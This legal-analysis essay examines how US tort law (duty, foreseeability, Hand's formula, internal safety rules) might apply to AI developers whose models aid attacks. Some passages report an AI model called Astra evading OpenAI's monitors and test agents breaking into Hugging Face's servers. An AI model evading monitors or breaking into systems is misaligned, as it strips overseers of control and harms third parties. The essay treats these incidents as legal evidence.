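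In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. They write that American courts judge a company by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows. They presume that courts would regard NIST's recommendations as reasonable, because the agency has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted widely. The leading developers have also acknowledged catastrophic risks and made public commitments on safety, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the recommendations as excessive.

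Kierans and colleagues apply this to one item in NIST's generative AI profile, which suggests that companies have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They conclude that a company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that followed from not having one. They add that many developers already appear to be in breach of their duty of care, unless those developers have unpublished plans.

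The case survey supports part of this argument. Courts admit voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, and such standards can influence a jury. Kierans and colleagues concede that they are "not automatically binding", but are right about their "legal force" if the term means that a developer may have to explain to a jury why it ignored NIST's advice.

Their conclusion that a company without a plan would be in breach goes further than the cases. *The T.J. Hooper* establishes that a trade's habits do not bind a court, but that does not make an agency's suggestions binding. Hand considered what a radio cost, how well it worked and what it would have prevented, and a court would have to ask similar questions about a plan to halt. NIST also says companies may apply its framework "as best suits their needs", so a developer could depart from an individual suggestion and still claim to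 have followed the framework.

The evidence about the companies' promises is also too weak to support the argument. Kierans and colleagues say that developers committed to following NIST's standards, but they rely on a weaker passage from commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. In it the companies agreed to work towards sharing information, and NIST's framework appears as an example of a forum or mechanism through which they could develop and adopt shared standards. The passage shows that the companies knew of the framework and thought it worth mentioning, but it does not commit them to carrying out every action that NIST later suggested.

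It is also unclear whether the leading developers still lack a plan. Kierans and colleagues relied on a source published in 2024, and in its 2025 framework OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level. A claimant could argue that this promise is too vague to count as a plan, and the findings of Stelling and colleagues on discretionary wording would support that criticism of the industry in general. But the dispute would then be about the quality of the plan, and NIST's one-sentence suggestion offers little guidance on that.

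A claimant who persuaded the jury that a reasonable developer would have had a plan would still have to show that a developer with a plan would have stopped in time.

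## Does a published warning make a later attack foreseeable?

A published warning will usually show that a general kind of attack was foreseeable, but this helps a claimant more in proving that the developer owed a duty of care than in proving that it was careless. A judge deciding the duty question looks at broad categories of harm, so even a vague warning is useful evidence. Jurors deciding whether the developer was careless need to know how likely an attack seemed and what would have prevented it, and many system cards contain little about either.

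### Duty in California

Two of the three government and nonprofit lawsuits from 2026 are in San Francisco, so California's rules on duty are a good place to start. Courts there make exceptions to the general duty of reasonable care only for clear policy reasons. They look for those reasons using seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host knew about. Three of the factors concern foreseeability: whether harm to the plaintiff was foreseeable, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury. The other four are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community, and insurance.

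Claimants would rely heavily on the California Supreme Court's *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016). In the 1970s Johnny Kesner spent about three nights a week with an uncle who worked at a brake-shoe factory, and they sometimes roughhoused while the uncle was still in his work clothes. Kesner later died of mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos. The court held that companies using asbestos had a duty to take reasonable care to stop workers from carrying it home to members of their households.

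The judges asked whether the whole category of conduct was likely enough to cause the kind of harm Kesner suffered, not whether the factory's owner could have foreseen his particular illness. The harm did not have to be more likely than not, as long as a reasonably thoughtful person "would take account of it in guiding practical conduct". The companies also did not need to know exactly how the dust would reach anyone.

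Published documents supplied much of the proof. Federal rules from 1972 required employers to provide separate lockers for work clothes and street clothes. A 1965 journal article had reported deaths among people whose only exposure came from living with an asbestos worker. The companies objected that scientists had not yet agreed on the danger of take-home exposure. The court replied that the companies had cited no authority requiring a consensus.

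*California's Latest Litigation Invitation* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2017), written by a law firm that had been appellate counsel in the case, argues that the court "sidestepped" the objection by asking whether exposure was foreseeable when the dispute was about whether harm was foreseeable. The argument has some force, since it is easier to foresee that dust will settle on a jacket than that small amounts of it will cause cancer. But the court also cited the regulators' view that the consequences were grave enough to justify acting on the best evidence available.

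If rules written for a whole industry could make a harm foreseeable, a developer's report on its own model should be able to as well. The ruling also suggests that a developer's saying "we cannot rule it out" may be enough at this stage, because a duty can arise before the science is settled.

*Kesner* also gives developers one argument. The court limited the duty to people who lived with the worker because it feared claims from fellow bus passengers and restaurant customers. A pathogen could injure almost anyone, so a judge would have no obvious way to set a similar limit. However, the court refused to treat the cost of compensating past victims as a reason to deny a duty. The relevant burden was the cost of taking care, so a developer could not escape a duty just because the catastrophe was enormous.

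### When a criminal causes the harm

Kesner's uncle did nothing wrong by going home from work, but a terrorist or hacker commits a crime, and people generally have no duty to protect others from criminals. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court set out how judges should approach such cases. They first look for a special relationship between the defendant and either the victim or the wrongdoer, or for some other recognised source of a duty to protect. If they find one, they use the *Rowland* factors to decide whether to limit the duty.

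A body can know about a danger, and even write safety rules about it, without owing a duty to protect people from it. In *Brown*, three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued USA Taekwondo and the United States Olympic Committee. They alleged that abuse by coaches had been a known problem since the 1980s, and that the Committee had ordered each sport to adopt a protection programme and had put USA Taekwondo on probation for being late with it. An appeals court held that the Committee owed them no duty because it had no special relationship with them or with the coach. The state's supreme court affirmed that judgment without reviewing how the appeals court had applied the test to each defendant.

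Claimants in an AI case would cite a footnote in which the California Supreme Court explained that the no-duty rule does not protect a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk. They would argue that a developer that releases a dangerous model, unlike a passer-by who fails to stop a mugging, owes the ordinary duty of care.

This makes uplift relevant to duty as well as causation. A card reporting that a model substantially helps attackers is evidence that releasing the model increased the danger, and that may matter more than the card's value as a prediction. A precautionary label is weaker evidence of increased danger. A finding of no uplift would support the developer's argument that it played no meaningful part in the attack.

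If the footnote did not apply, the claimant would probably have to show a special relationship. One kind depends on an ability to control the dangerous person. A developer has some control over someone who uses its model online, because it can suspend their account. But the court's examples were relationships such as employer and employee or parent and child, which are very different from a company's relationship with one of its millions of customers. A developer has even less control over someone who has downloaded a model and runs it privately.

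### The Gilead drug cases

California's most recent major ruling on duty favours developers. In the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, people who had taken an HIV drug called TDF sued its maker, Gilead, over kidney, bone and tooth injuries. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but alleged that Gilead had delayed a replacement, TAF, that it knew was safer. In August 2026 the court ordered judgment for Gilead, holding that a drug maker owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one.

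Much of the opinion concerns what Gilead could have known. The plaintiffs relied largely on a two-week trial with 30 patients, of whom 20 took TAF. The majority thought that a company cannot truly know how safe a drug is before it completes large late-stage trials, and noted that only about a third of drugs in mid-stage trials advance to late-stage ones. The plaintiffs' injuries also depended on decisions by regulators and doctors, whom Gilead did not control. One justice dissented and would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew.

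A developer could argue that its own tests are just as preliminary. For example, the experts who rated ChatGPT agent ran no controlled trial. The California Supreme Court also worried that companies would avoid early studies if plaintiffs could use the results against them, and developers raise a similar concern about system cards.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because Gilead's patients had to show that the company knew a *different* drug was safer than the one they took, while victims of an AI-assisted attack would be complaining about the model the developer released. It takes less evidence to foresee a danger than to know that one product is safer than another. The burdens also differ. Gilead expected to spend about $100 million on further trials and approval, and commercialising TAF took another five years, whereas a developer might only have had to switch on a filter it already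 had. Even *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, which has represented OpenAI, notes that the court's reasoning "turns heavily" on the lack of large-scale human testing.

Claimants may worry more about another part of the opinion, where the majority expressed "substantial doubt" that a drug maker's general duty goes beyond selling products free from defects. The majority left the question open, but the chief justice would have answered it in the manufacturer's favour. If a court treated an AI model as a product and extended that reasoning, the claimant would have to prove that the model was defective, perhaps because it lacked a particular safeguard. Much of the same evidence would still be relevant under California's risk-benefit test for defective designs.

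### Foreseeable crime, breach and scope of liability

Once there is a duty, § 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts allows a jury to find a defendant negligent for conduct that foreseeably combines with or permits another person's misconduct. A warning about terrorists or hackers is good evidence that their misconduct was foreseeable, but it does not by itself prove that the developer was negligent.

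The developer might then argue that the criminal's free choice broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Section 34 covers such independent acts and applies the same test as § 29, which is whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. A criminal's involvement therefore does not automatically end the developer's liability.

This rule suits claimants in AI cases, as a contrast with *Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003) shows. In that case, a tyre failed and left a driver stranded, and a stranger abducted and murdered her. Nebraska's supreme court upheld the dismissal of the claim against the carmaker. A bad tyre is dangerous mainly because it may cause a crash, and murder is a different kind of harm. But a biological filter is meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons. If a developer carelessly leaves the filter out and a terrorist uses the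 model to make a weapon, the attack is the harm that made the omission careless. A system card that explains what the filter is for may therefore be most useful as evidence on this point.

State courts may still disagree. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects some to treat misuse as an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation, and others to treat it as foreseeable, particularly where warnings or safeguards were inadequate. Florida courts consider foreseeability twice. They look for a general zone of risk when deciding duty, and look more closely at the particular injury when deciding proximate cause. A general warning might therefore be enough for duty but leave proximate cause open to substantial dispute.

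### How specific the notice must be

A general warning may be enough to make a later attack foreseeable, but more specific knowledge makes it easier to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The table compares a general warning with two kinds of more specific evidence.

| What the developer knew | Value on duty and scope | Value on breach | Value for punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
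| The model might help someone make a biological weapon | Often enough to show the general type of harm | Limited: it gives a reason for precautions without identifying one | Weak by itself |
| In testing, a certain method got past a certain filter | Adds detail, and links the attack to a known gap | Strong, if the developer could have closed the gap | Strong, if managers knew and did nothing |
| Someone had already caused similar harm through the same gap | Makes it very hard to call the harm unforeseeable | Strongest, because it is also evidence of likelihood | Strongest, if the gap stayed open |

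A weakness found in testing is useful evidence only if it contributed to the injury. Astra's ability to evade some of OpenAI's monitors would be important evidence if an agent evaded them and then attacked somebody, but nearly irrelevant if a hacker got past the model's refusals. If the developer fixed the weakness and tested the fix, the same passage in the card would help the defence.

Developers have good reason to leave the details of an unfixed weakness out of a public card, because attackers could read them. The most specific evidence of notice will therefore often be in internal reports and emails. A claimant with just the published card may be able to prove only that the developer knew its filters, like all filters, were imperfect.

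American courts generally accept an earlier accident as proof of notice only if it was substantially similar to the later one. The attack on Hugging Face would be powerful evidence if OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's servers in a similar way. It would add little if a terrorist used a public chatbot to design a pathogen, because the precaution that failed in July 2026 was containment during a test.

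### Putting the developer's own estimate into Hand's formula

The formula from *Carroll Towing* shows why a vague warning may not be enough to prove breach. Suppose a developer releases a model without a biological filter. The numbers here are invented. The filter would cost $15 million a year, including the harm to researchers whose legitimate questions it blocks. An attack would cause $100 billion in losses, and the filter would stop 40% of the attacks that the model would otherwise make possible.

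In an internal memo, the developer's staff put the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000. The filter would lower that chance by 40%, or by 4 in 10,000, and this reduction is the P in the formula:

P × L = 0.0004 × $100 billion = $40 million

This is more than the $15 million burden, so leaving the filter out was negligent. The table shows the result if the memo's figure is 1 in 10,000 instead.

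| | Estimate of 1 in 1,000 | Estimate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the yearly chance of an attack (P) | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| Loss if an attack happens (L) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly loss prevented (P × L) | $40 million | $4 million |
| Yearly burden of the filter (B) | $15 million | $15 million |
| Result | Negligent to omit the filter | Not negligent to omit it |

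The result changes when the chance of an attack is about 1 in 2,700. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. Jurors might then decide the case based on the memo, because they would have few better numbers.

Jurors would not have to accept the developer's own estimate of the risk, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have thought. A carelessly low estimate would therefore not protect the company, and a high one would not bind it. The staff might have chosen a pessimistic number for planning purposes, as engineers often do, and the company could call them as witnesses to explain that. But it would also have to explain why it released the model without acting on the figure.

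Most public cards contain no such figure. A developer that writes "we cannot rule out" a dangerous ability has not said whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. At 1 in a million, the filter in the example would prevent only $40,000 of expected loss a year, and the developer would not have to use it under the formula.

The phrase can still be enough where the harm is grave and the precaution affordable. If the loss were $1 trillion, a chance of only about 1 in 27,000 would justify the burden of the filter. The asbestos regulators quoted in *Kesner* reasoned similarly when they called for action "on the basis of the best evidence available now". A claimant would need some evidence that the chance was more than trivial, such as expert testimony or results from similar models, but would not have to show that an attack was probable.

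This reasoning needs a limit. If the potential loss (L) is large enough, the test would require almost any precaution, including never releasing the model, unless the burden (B) also counts everything the public would lose because of the precaution. Courts consider only risks that a reasonable person would take into account, so they can disregard a danger that is merely imaginable. A developer that has written about a danger, tested for it and named it in its safety framework would struggle to argue that the danger is merely imaginable.

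### What a finding of no uplift proves

A developer that tested for uplift before the release can use a finding of little or none as evidence that informed people looked for the danger and did not see much. That finding lowers the probability of harm that a reasonable company would have assumed. Under *Brown*, it also supports the developer's argument that the release did not increase the risk.

The value of that evidence depends on how the test was done, including whether the testers used a version of the model without refusals, how long they had, and whether they tried the method the attacker later used. Signature Science's finding on ChatGPT agent concerned new threats, so it would be little defence if someone used the model to make a known threat.

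*Gilead* could count against a developer here. If a short test on a few people is not enough for a company to know that a drug is safer, it is also not enough for a developer to know that its model is harmless. A claimant might even use poor testing as the main evidence of carelessness.

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* proposes standards that could help separate good tests from poor ones. Rane would have the law presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do. A developer could rebut the proposed presumptions with evidence such as published analyses of the model's full range of behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses, and data and code that outsiders can check. The proposed standards don't bind courts, but a claimant's expert could use them to criticise a finding of no uplift, and a developer whose tests met them would have a much stronger defence.

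### What the developer knew, and when

Foreseeability depends on the information available when the defendant acted. The California Supreme Court stressed this in *Gilead*, quoting an earlier decision's remark that "with hindsight, everything is foreseeable". In *Kesner*, the court relied on rules and studies that existed at the time of the exposures. A system card from 2026 therefore cannot by itself prove what a developer knew in 2025.

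*Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) shows how strict courts can be about the timing of published evidence. The plaintiffs had lost before a jury and appealed, according to Leagle. The engineering standard in that case was only a year too late to prove what was widely known, and AI models change far more in a year than electrical equipment did in the 1970s.

Louisiana has a similar rule for product designs. Under the statute reprinted in Justia's *Manufacturer knowledge, design feasibility and burden of proof* (2006), a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that, when the product left its control, it did not know of the danger and could not have known of it from the scientific and technological knowledge reasonably available. One issue in *Mine Safety Appliance v. Holmes*, a Mississippi case on FindLaw, was whether a respirator maker knew or should have known of a danger from silica "in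 1958 through 1964".

Under the rule, the September 2026 finding that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity does not show what OpenAI knew in July 2025, when it placed ChatGPT agent below the High level. OpenAI's later forecasts that its models would soon reach the High level are better evidence, but only for decisions it made after writing them.

A later discovery can still help a claimant indirectly. Suppose researchers test an old model in 2026 and find a dangerous ability that it had all along. Their finding does not prove what the developer actually knew in 2025, but it may support constructive notice if the same test was available then and a reasonable developer would have run it. The claimant would need expert testimony to establish this. If the test method was invented in 2026, the developer can credibly argue that it could not have run the test in 2025.

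Online models also make it harder to decide which date counts. A drill leaves the factory once, but a company that runs a model on its own servers decides every day to keep offering it. If the developer learns of a weakness in March and someone exploits it in June, its ignorance at the January launch is a weak defence. A company that let people download the model in January has less control over it by then, but might still have to warn them. Och makes the broader point that an unforeseeable harm may become foreseeable from one year to the next.

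### Unpredictable models

Some scholars argue that AI creates a deeper problem because even its makers cannot predict what it will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) traces this idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products. On this view, a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, so society must either ban it or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

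In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an autonomous system puts distance between a human instruction and the eventual harm, which users and developers can use to shield themselves from liability in court. The problem grows when one agent creates others, because it becomes harder to tell whose choice led to which outcome. They cite the legal scholars Ryan Calo, Yavar Bathaee and Matthew Scherer, who have all written about the difficulty that unpredictable AI poses for liability rules.

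Their own answer is for a court to examine what goals the system pursued, how it predicted the results of its actions and what safeguards it had, and to treat these as indirect evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people who shaped it. The court would then map how each person or company contributed to the harm. The safeguards would probably be the most useful evidence in a negligence case, because a missing safeguard is a human omission, however strangely the model behaved.

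Rane agrees that people cannot instinctively foresee harmful AI behaviour, but argues that developers are different because they know their models will do unexpected things and can run tests to learn more. Rane's paradox is that the companies best able to make harm foreseeable currently have the least incentive to look for it. A rule that excused developers whenever a harm surprised them would weaken that incentive further, because they would benefit from knowing less.

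The unpredictability argument is weak when a person misuses a model. A terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen wants the result that developers have warned about, and the model's inner workings do not make that result surprising. The argument is stronger when an agent acts on its own, as happened at Hugging Face. Even then, California requires only that the general character of the harm be foreseeable. A developer that has seen its agents break into other people's computers cannot say that the next break-in is unforeseeable just because it used a new method. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

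Jurors who reasoned that way too quickly would be mistaken, because a careful developer can also have an accident. Unpredictability may be a better defence on breach than on foreseeability. If nobody knows how an agent will fail, it is harder to identify a reasonable precaution, other than not running the agent, that would have prevented the failure. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Under negligence law, a developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing to the people its agents harmed. That may be a reason for legislators to adopt strict liability, but it does not make the harm unforeseeable.

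A state's highest court could do the most to settle the question by ruling in a suit brought by people injured when a criminal used a released model. The court would have to decide whether a developer increases the risk, in the sense of the footnote in *Brown*, by releasing a model that its own tests showed was useful to attackers. If so, the developer owes the ordinary duty of care, and jurors can consider how specific its warnings were and what it did about them. If not, the victims would need another source of duty, and their case might not reach a jury however detailed the system card was.

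## Does breaking one's own framework prove negligence?

American courts do not automatically find a company negligent for breaking its own safety rules. They disagree about how much the violation proves, and in at least one state a court may keep the rule from the jury. None of the leading decisions involves an AI developer.

A hypothetical case shows how the disagreement would affect a developer. The developer's framework requires it to have a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens before it releases any model that has crossed a biological threshold. Tests in February show that a new model has crossed the threshold. The filter will be ready on March 15, but a rival is about to launch, and the developer releases the model without the filter on March 1. On March 8 a terrorist uses the model to help make a pathogen, and the attack that follows kills hundreds of people. We assume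 that the developer owed the victims a duty of care.

### States that let the jury weigh the rule

California's approach is one of the most favourable to victims. In January 1962, a Los Angeles police officer, Abraham Weber, collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Weber was driving to a suspected bank robbery with his siren on. Dillenbeck died two days later. Witnesses said Dillenbeck had a green light, and several put Weber's speed at 40 to 60 miles an hour, though Weber said 30. The police department's training bulletins advised officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against the signal. The trial judge kept the bulletins from the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two.

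In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a majority of the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment. It reasoned that an employer's safety rules reflect "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions" by an organisation that also has work to do. Jurors who must balance safety against speed can learn from how the defendant balanced them. The court also reasoned that a worker who disobeys an employer's safety rule may simply be careless, whether or not the rule was a good one.

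A California jury would therefore probably see the hypothetical framework. The developer knew its product and its costs, and it had decided that a filter was worth waiting for. The point about disobedience would apply to an engineer who launched the model without permission, but it applies less well if the company's leaders approved the early release, because then nobody disobeyed an employer.

The developer could reply that it wrote the rule out of "an excess of caution", or that the rule did not suit the circumstances. The court's example of a possibly excessive rule was a bulletin telling officers to assume that all other motorists are partially deaf. The developer would find it harder to dismiss a filter that way if it had made the filter a condition of release.

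Massachusetts takes a similar approach. In December 2000 a dump truck reversed into and killed a police officer directing traffic at a paving site. The truck had no back-up alarm. No statute required one, but the company's safety manual did, and the driver knew the alarm was missing. In *Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court voted four to three to uphold the company's conviction for motor vehicle homicide, a crime that requires only ordinary negligence. The majority held that breaking an employer's rule for the safety of others is evidence of negligence. It treated departures from custom the same way, citing section 13 of the Restatement (Third) and its comment f.

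The dissenters looked at how the company applied its rule. The driver had reported the missing alarm daily for at least two weeks, and nobody at the company had ever heard of a truck being taken out of service for lack of one. The dissenters thought it odd to fault him for breaking a rule the company did not enforce. An AI developer that often released models before every safeguard was ready could similarly argue that its written rule was never the rule it actually applied. But the dissenters were judging the driver, whose conduct the law attributed to the company. If jurors were judging the company's own decisions, a habit of ignoring a safety rule would probably count against it.

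Massachusetts also limits the use of safety rules. According to the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025), a safety rule cannot create a duty where none exists, and a court admits it only if it was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The pathogen filter in the hypothetical meets that condition.

### New York's exception for strict rules

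Under the New York Court of Appeals' 1992 decision in *Sherman v. Robinson*, breaking an internal rule "cannot be considered evidence of negligence" if the rule demands more than reasonable care. The court relied on that decision in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005). In December 2001, Estelle Gilson stood up at the opera to let a man with Parkinson's disease return to his seat after the lights had gone down. He fell onto her and knocked her down four steps. The opera's guidelines told staff to escort ticket holders with flashlights when the lights were low, but nobody had escorted him. The court affirmed the dismissal of Gilson's claim, with one judge dissenting. The majority held that the opera had no duty to escort the man and that its guidelines went beyond ordinary care.

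New York judges apply this exception even to rules plainly about safety. In *Asantewaa v City of New York*, a case about a fall in an ambulance, the fire department's rules required crews to make sure that passengers wore seatbelts. The court held that the law did not require this for adults, so breaking the rules could not make the city liable. In *Merino v City of New York*, the court found it an error even to let jurors see part of a transit authority rule that was stricter than the law. But breaking a rule that is no stricter than reasonable care may be some evidence of negligence, as *Pomahac v TrizecHahn* confirms.

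The weakness of this test is that a judge has to decide what reasonable care required before deciding whether jurors may consider the rule on that same question. That may be manageable for flashlights, but it would be very hard for the hypothetical filter. In the earlier illustration of Hand's formula, the filter prevented $40 million of expected loss a year, or about $1.5 million in two weeks, if the yearly chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000. If waiting two weeks would have cost the developer and its customers $10 million, the framework demanded more than the formula does, and a New York judge might exclude it. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the filter prevents about $15 million of expected loss in two weeks, and the same rule is admissible.

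The ruling could therefore depend on a number that neither side can prove. The victims might avoid the problem by pointing to a cheaper precaution, such as offering the model only to vetted customers until the filter was ready. They could also use the framework to show that the developer knew of the danger.

The New York Appellate Division's ruling in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, which the higher court affirmed, excluded strict rules "at least where" the injured person had not relied on them to their detriment. It also leaves open whether such rules count when the person did rely on them. A hospital that bought the model because of the framework might have relied on it, but most of the people killed by a pathogen would never have read it.

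### States that keep the rule from setting the standard

Other courts are less concerned with whether jurors see a company's rule than with how they use it. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Indiana. Under the store's manual, staff had to clean up spills immediately and never leave one unattended, although witnesses disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. The judge told jurors that violations of the manual tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary. The jury assessed Wright's damages at $600,000 and deducted 30% for her own carelessness.

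In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. The court reasoned that a store may have a rule about spills because it wants to look tidy or chooses to do more than the law requires. Even if the manual expressed Wal-Mart's view of ordinary care, that view was irrelevant because the legal standard is objective. The court added that, for the same reason, a company's sincere belief that it is being careful enough is no defence if it is not. Wal-Mart had agreed to let jurors see the manual, and the court did not suggest that they should not have seen it.

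The Michigan Supreme Court took a similar position in *Meyers v Rieck* (2022). A nursing home's standing order told staff to contact a doctor immediately if a patient vomited more than once in 24 hours. After a patient with a feeding tube vomited a second time, a nurse waited at least 20 minutes before calling, failed to reach the doctor, told his supervisor and went on his break. The patient died. The court rejected a claim based only on violating the order. But it disagreed with the lower court that such orders are irrelevant, and held that jurors may consider them if the judge explains that they do not set the standard of care.

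Texas courts expect an expert to connect a company's rule to what careful companies do. In *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham* (Texas Supreme Court, 2004), a refrigerated trailer broke away from its tractor and overturned, injuring the driver. Federal rules required yearly inspections, while FFE inspected its trailers every 60 days. The driver's expert knew of no industry standard and called 60 days reasonable because FFE had chosen it. The trial judge excluded that opinion, and the supreme court held that FFE's policy, "taken alone", did not establish what a reasonably prudent operator would do. An article on JD Supra describes this as a ruling that company policies are no evidence of the standard of care. The court's wording is narrower and does not rule out testimony from an expert who has independent reasons for thinking the policy sensible.

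Virginia has gone furthest in excluding a company's internal rules as evidence. In *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey* (1915), its highest court held that a railway's private operating rules were inadmissible because the law, not the company, sets the company's duty to others. KPM Law's *Your Company's Policies, Procedures and Safety Rules* reports that the court reaffirmed this principle in 1983. Part of the argument is that it would be unfair to let opponents use a company's rules to prove it was careless when the company may not use them to prove it was careful.

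Jurors in Indiana or Michigan would probably see the hypothetical framework, along with a warning about its limits. In Texas, the victims' expert would have to explain why a careful developer would have waited for the filter, perhaps by citing competitors' practice or research on biological weapons. In Virginia, the victims might have to prove the same thing without mentioning the framework. They could argue that a published framework is not a private rule, because the 1915 court stressed that the railway meant its rules only for employees and that the injured woman did not know of them. That argument would be stronger for a customer who had read the framework than for a stranger who had not.

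### Penalising strict rules and rewarding lax ones

The main reason to limit the role of internal rules is that the most careful companies tend to have the strictest ones. The Texas court quoted an earlier federal decision's reasoning that it would "unfairly penalize" hospitals to hold them liable for falling short of their own high standards when their care met the profession's. In 1904, Michigan's court warned that if a company's rules became admissions against it, the company would find it best to have none.

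California's court was not persuaded, reasoning that safety rules prevent accidents and so almost certainly reduce what an employer pays overall, and that the employer can always explain to jurors why a rule required more than the law did. The first reason is convincing for police cars, which have accidents every year, but less so for catastrophes. A developer might follow its framework for a decade without the framework preventing a single lawsuit, and then see it used against the company in the one trial that could ruin it.

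Even so, developers would probably not abandon their frameworks, since customers expect them and some laws now require them. If developers made the frameworks vaguer instead, jurors and everyone else would know less about which safeguards developers consider feasible.

The Michigan court pointed out that letting a company's internal rules set the standard of care would also protect lax companies. If the nursing home had told its nurses to wait a day before calling a doctor, the court would have been reluctant to treat following that instruction as reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend the lack of a filter by showing that its framework never mentioned one.

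Letting jurors see the rule with a warning is a reasonable compromise, but the warning may not be very effective. During jury selection in the Wal-Mart case, Wright's lawyer asked a prospective juror how she would feel if she had not followed the handbooks at her own job. She agreed that she would have fallen below what her company thought reasonable. Many jurors have worked under such rules and may judge a developer the same way, whatever the court tells them.

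### Whether the missing filter would have mattered

The victims also have to prove that the filter would probably have prevented the attack. The same issue divided the judges in the dump truck case. Other drivers had sounded their air horns, which were much louder than a back-up alarm, and the officer had not reacted. An intermediate court therefore thought it speculative that an alarm would have saved him. The majority of the high court disagreed, because an alarm makes a distinctive sound and would have gone off very close to him.

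Small changes to the facts of the hypothetical would change the answer.

| What the evidence shows | Effect on the victims' case |
|---|---|
| The finished filter blocks every request the terrorist made on March 8 | Strong evidence that waiting would have prevented the attack |
| The terrorist first used the model on March 20, with the filter running | The early release made no difference |
| The terrorist carried on after March 15 and got past the filter | The filter would probably not have stopped him earlier either |
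| A rival's model was already giving the same help | The developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway |

A precaution can be worth taking even if it fails too often for victims to prove that omitting it caused their harm. A filter that stops 40% of attacks may easily justify its cost under Hand's formula. But the victims must show that the filter would more likely than not have stopped the attack that harmed them, and a 40% success rate is not enough. They would need evidence about the particular terrorist, probably best found in the developer's log of his requests, which an expert could run through the finished filter.

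### Vague terms, exceptions and self-judged thresholds

The hypothetical framework is clearer than most real ones, which often call for major steps only "as appropriate". A rule that leaves this kind of discretion can still be useful in court. The Supreme Court of California noted that earlier courts had admitted a rule requiring train drivers to slow down a "sufficient" distance before a crossing, and another requiring a man at the rear of a train "when practicable". The test is whether the rule specifically indicates how the company balanced safety against efficiency. A rule so general that it merely restates the duty of care has no value as evidence. OpenAI's promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" is close to being that general, but its 35-second limit for halting a research model is not.

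A developer might also deny that a passage in its framework is a rule. Two judges dissented in *Dillenbeck* because they saw the police bulletins as illustrated lessons rather than orders. Hurwitz and Lu observe that "standard" can mean anything from a consensus document to "an internal aspiration", and developers have described some of their own proposals as aspirations.

Suppose the hypothetical framework included an exception that let the chief executive approve a release without the filter if the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, and the chief executive used it. The developer would have followed its framework, but the victims could still argue that the decision was careless, because a company's permission to itself is no defence under an objective standard. They would also have a record of who had considered the danger and why that person went ahead. If the framework required written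 reasons and nobody wrote any, the developer would have broken it, but the victims would have to show that writing the reasons down would have changed the decision.

Developers also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the February tests were ambiguous and the leadership decided the model fell short, the filter requirement never took effect. The victims would have to show, from the test results or staff emails, that this conclusion was unreasonable. *Dillenbeck* would help them too, because it requires a defendant with special knowledge to act as a reasonable person with that knowledge would. Jurors could therefore ask what a careful company would have done with the February results, however the developer's leadership had classified the model.

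A precautionary classification has the opposite effect. If the framework requires the filter for any model the developer treats as having crossed the threshold, the developer cannot excuse the early release by saying it was never sure the model had crossed it.

### Rewriting the rule before the release

A developer that cannot meet a commitment can change it. Suppose on February 20, after the tests, the hypothetical developer replaces the filter requirement with a promise of "appropriate safeguards", and releases the model on March 1. It has not broken its framework, because the version in force that day did not require a filter.

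The old version could still be evidence. In *Dillenbeck* the bulletins dated from 1949, 13 years before the crash, but both sides agreed they were the latest. The court said in a footnote that the city had to raise the point if the bulletins were no longer in effect. This suggests a replaced rule loses its force as a current instruction. The court did not decide whether an old rule could still show that a precaution was feasible, but its reasoning supports that use. If the developer thought the filter was feasible on February 19, it would need to explain what had changed by the next day.

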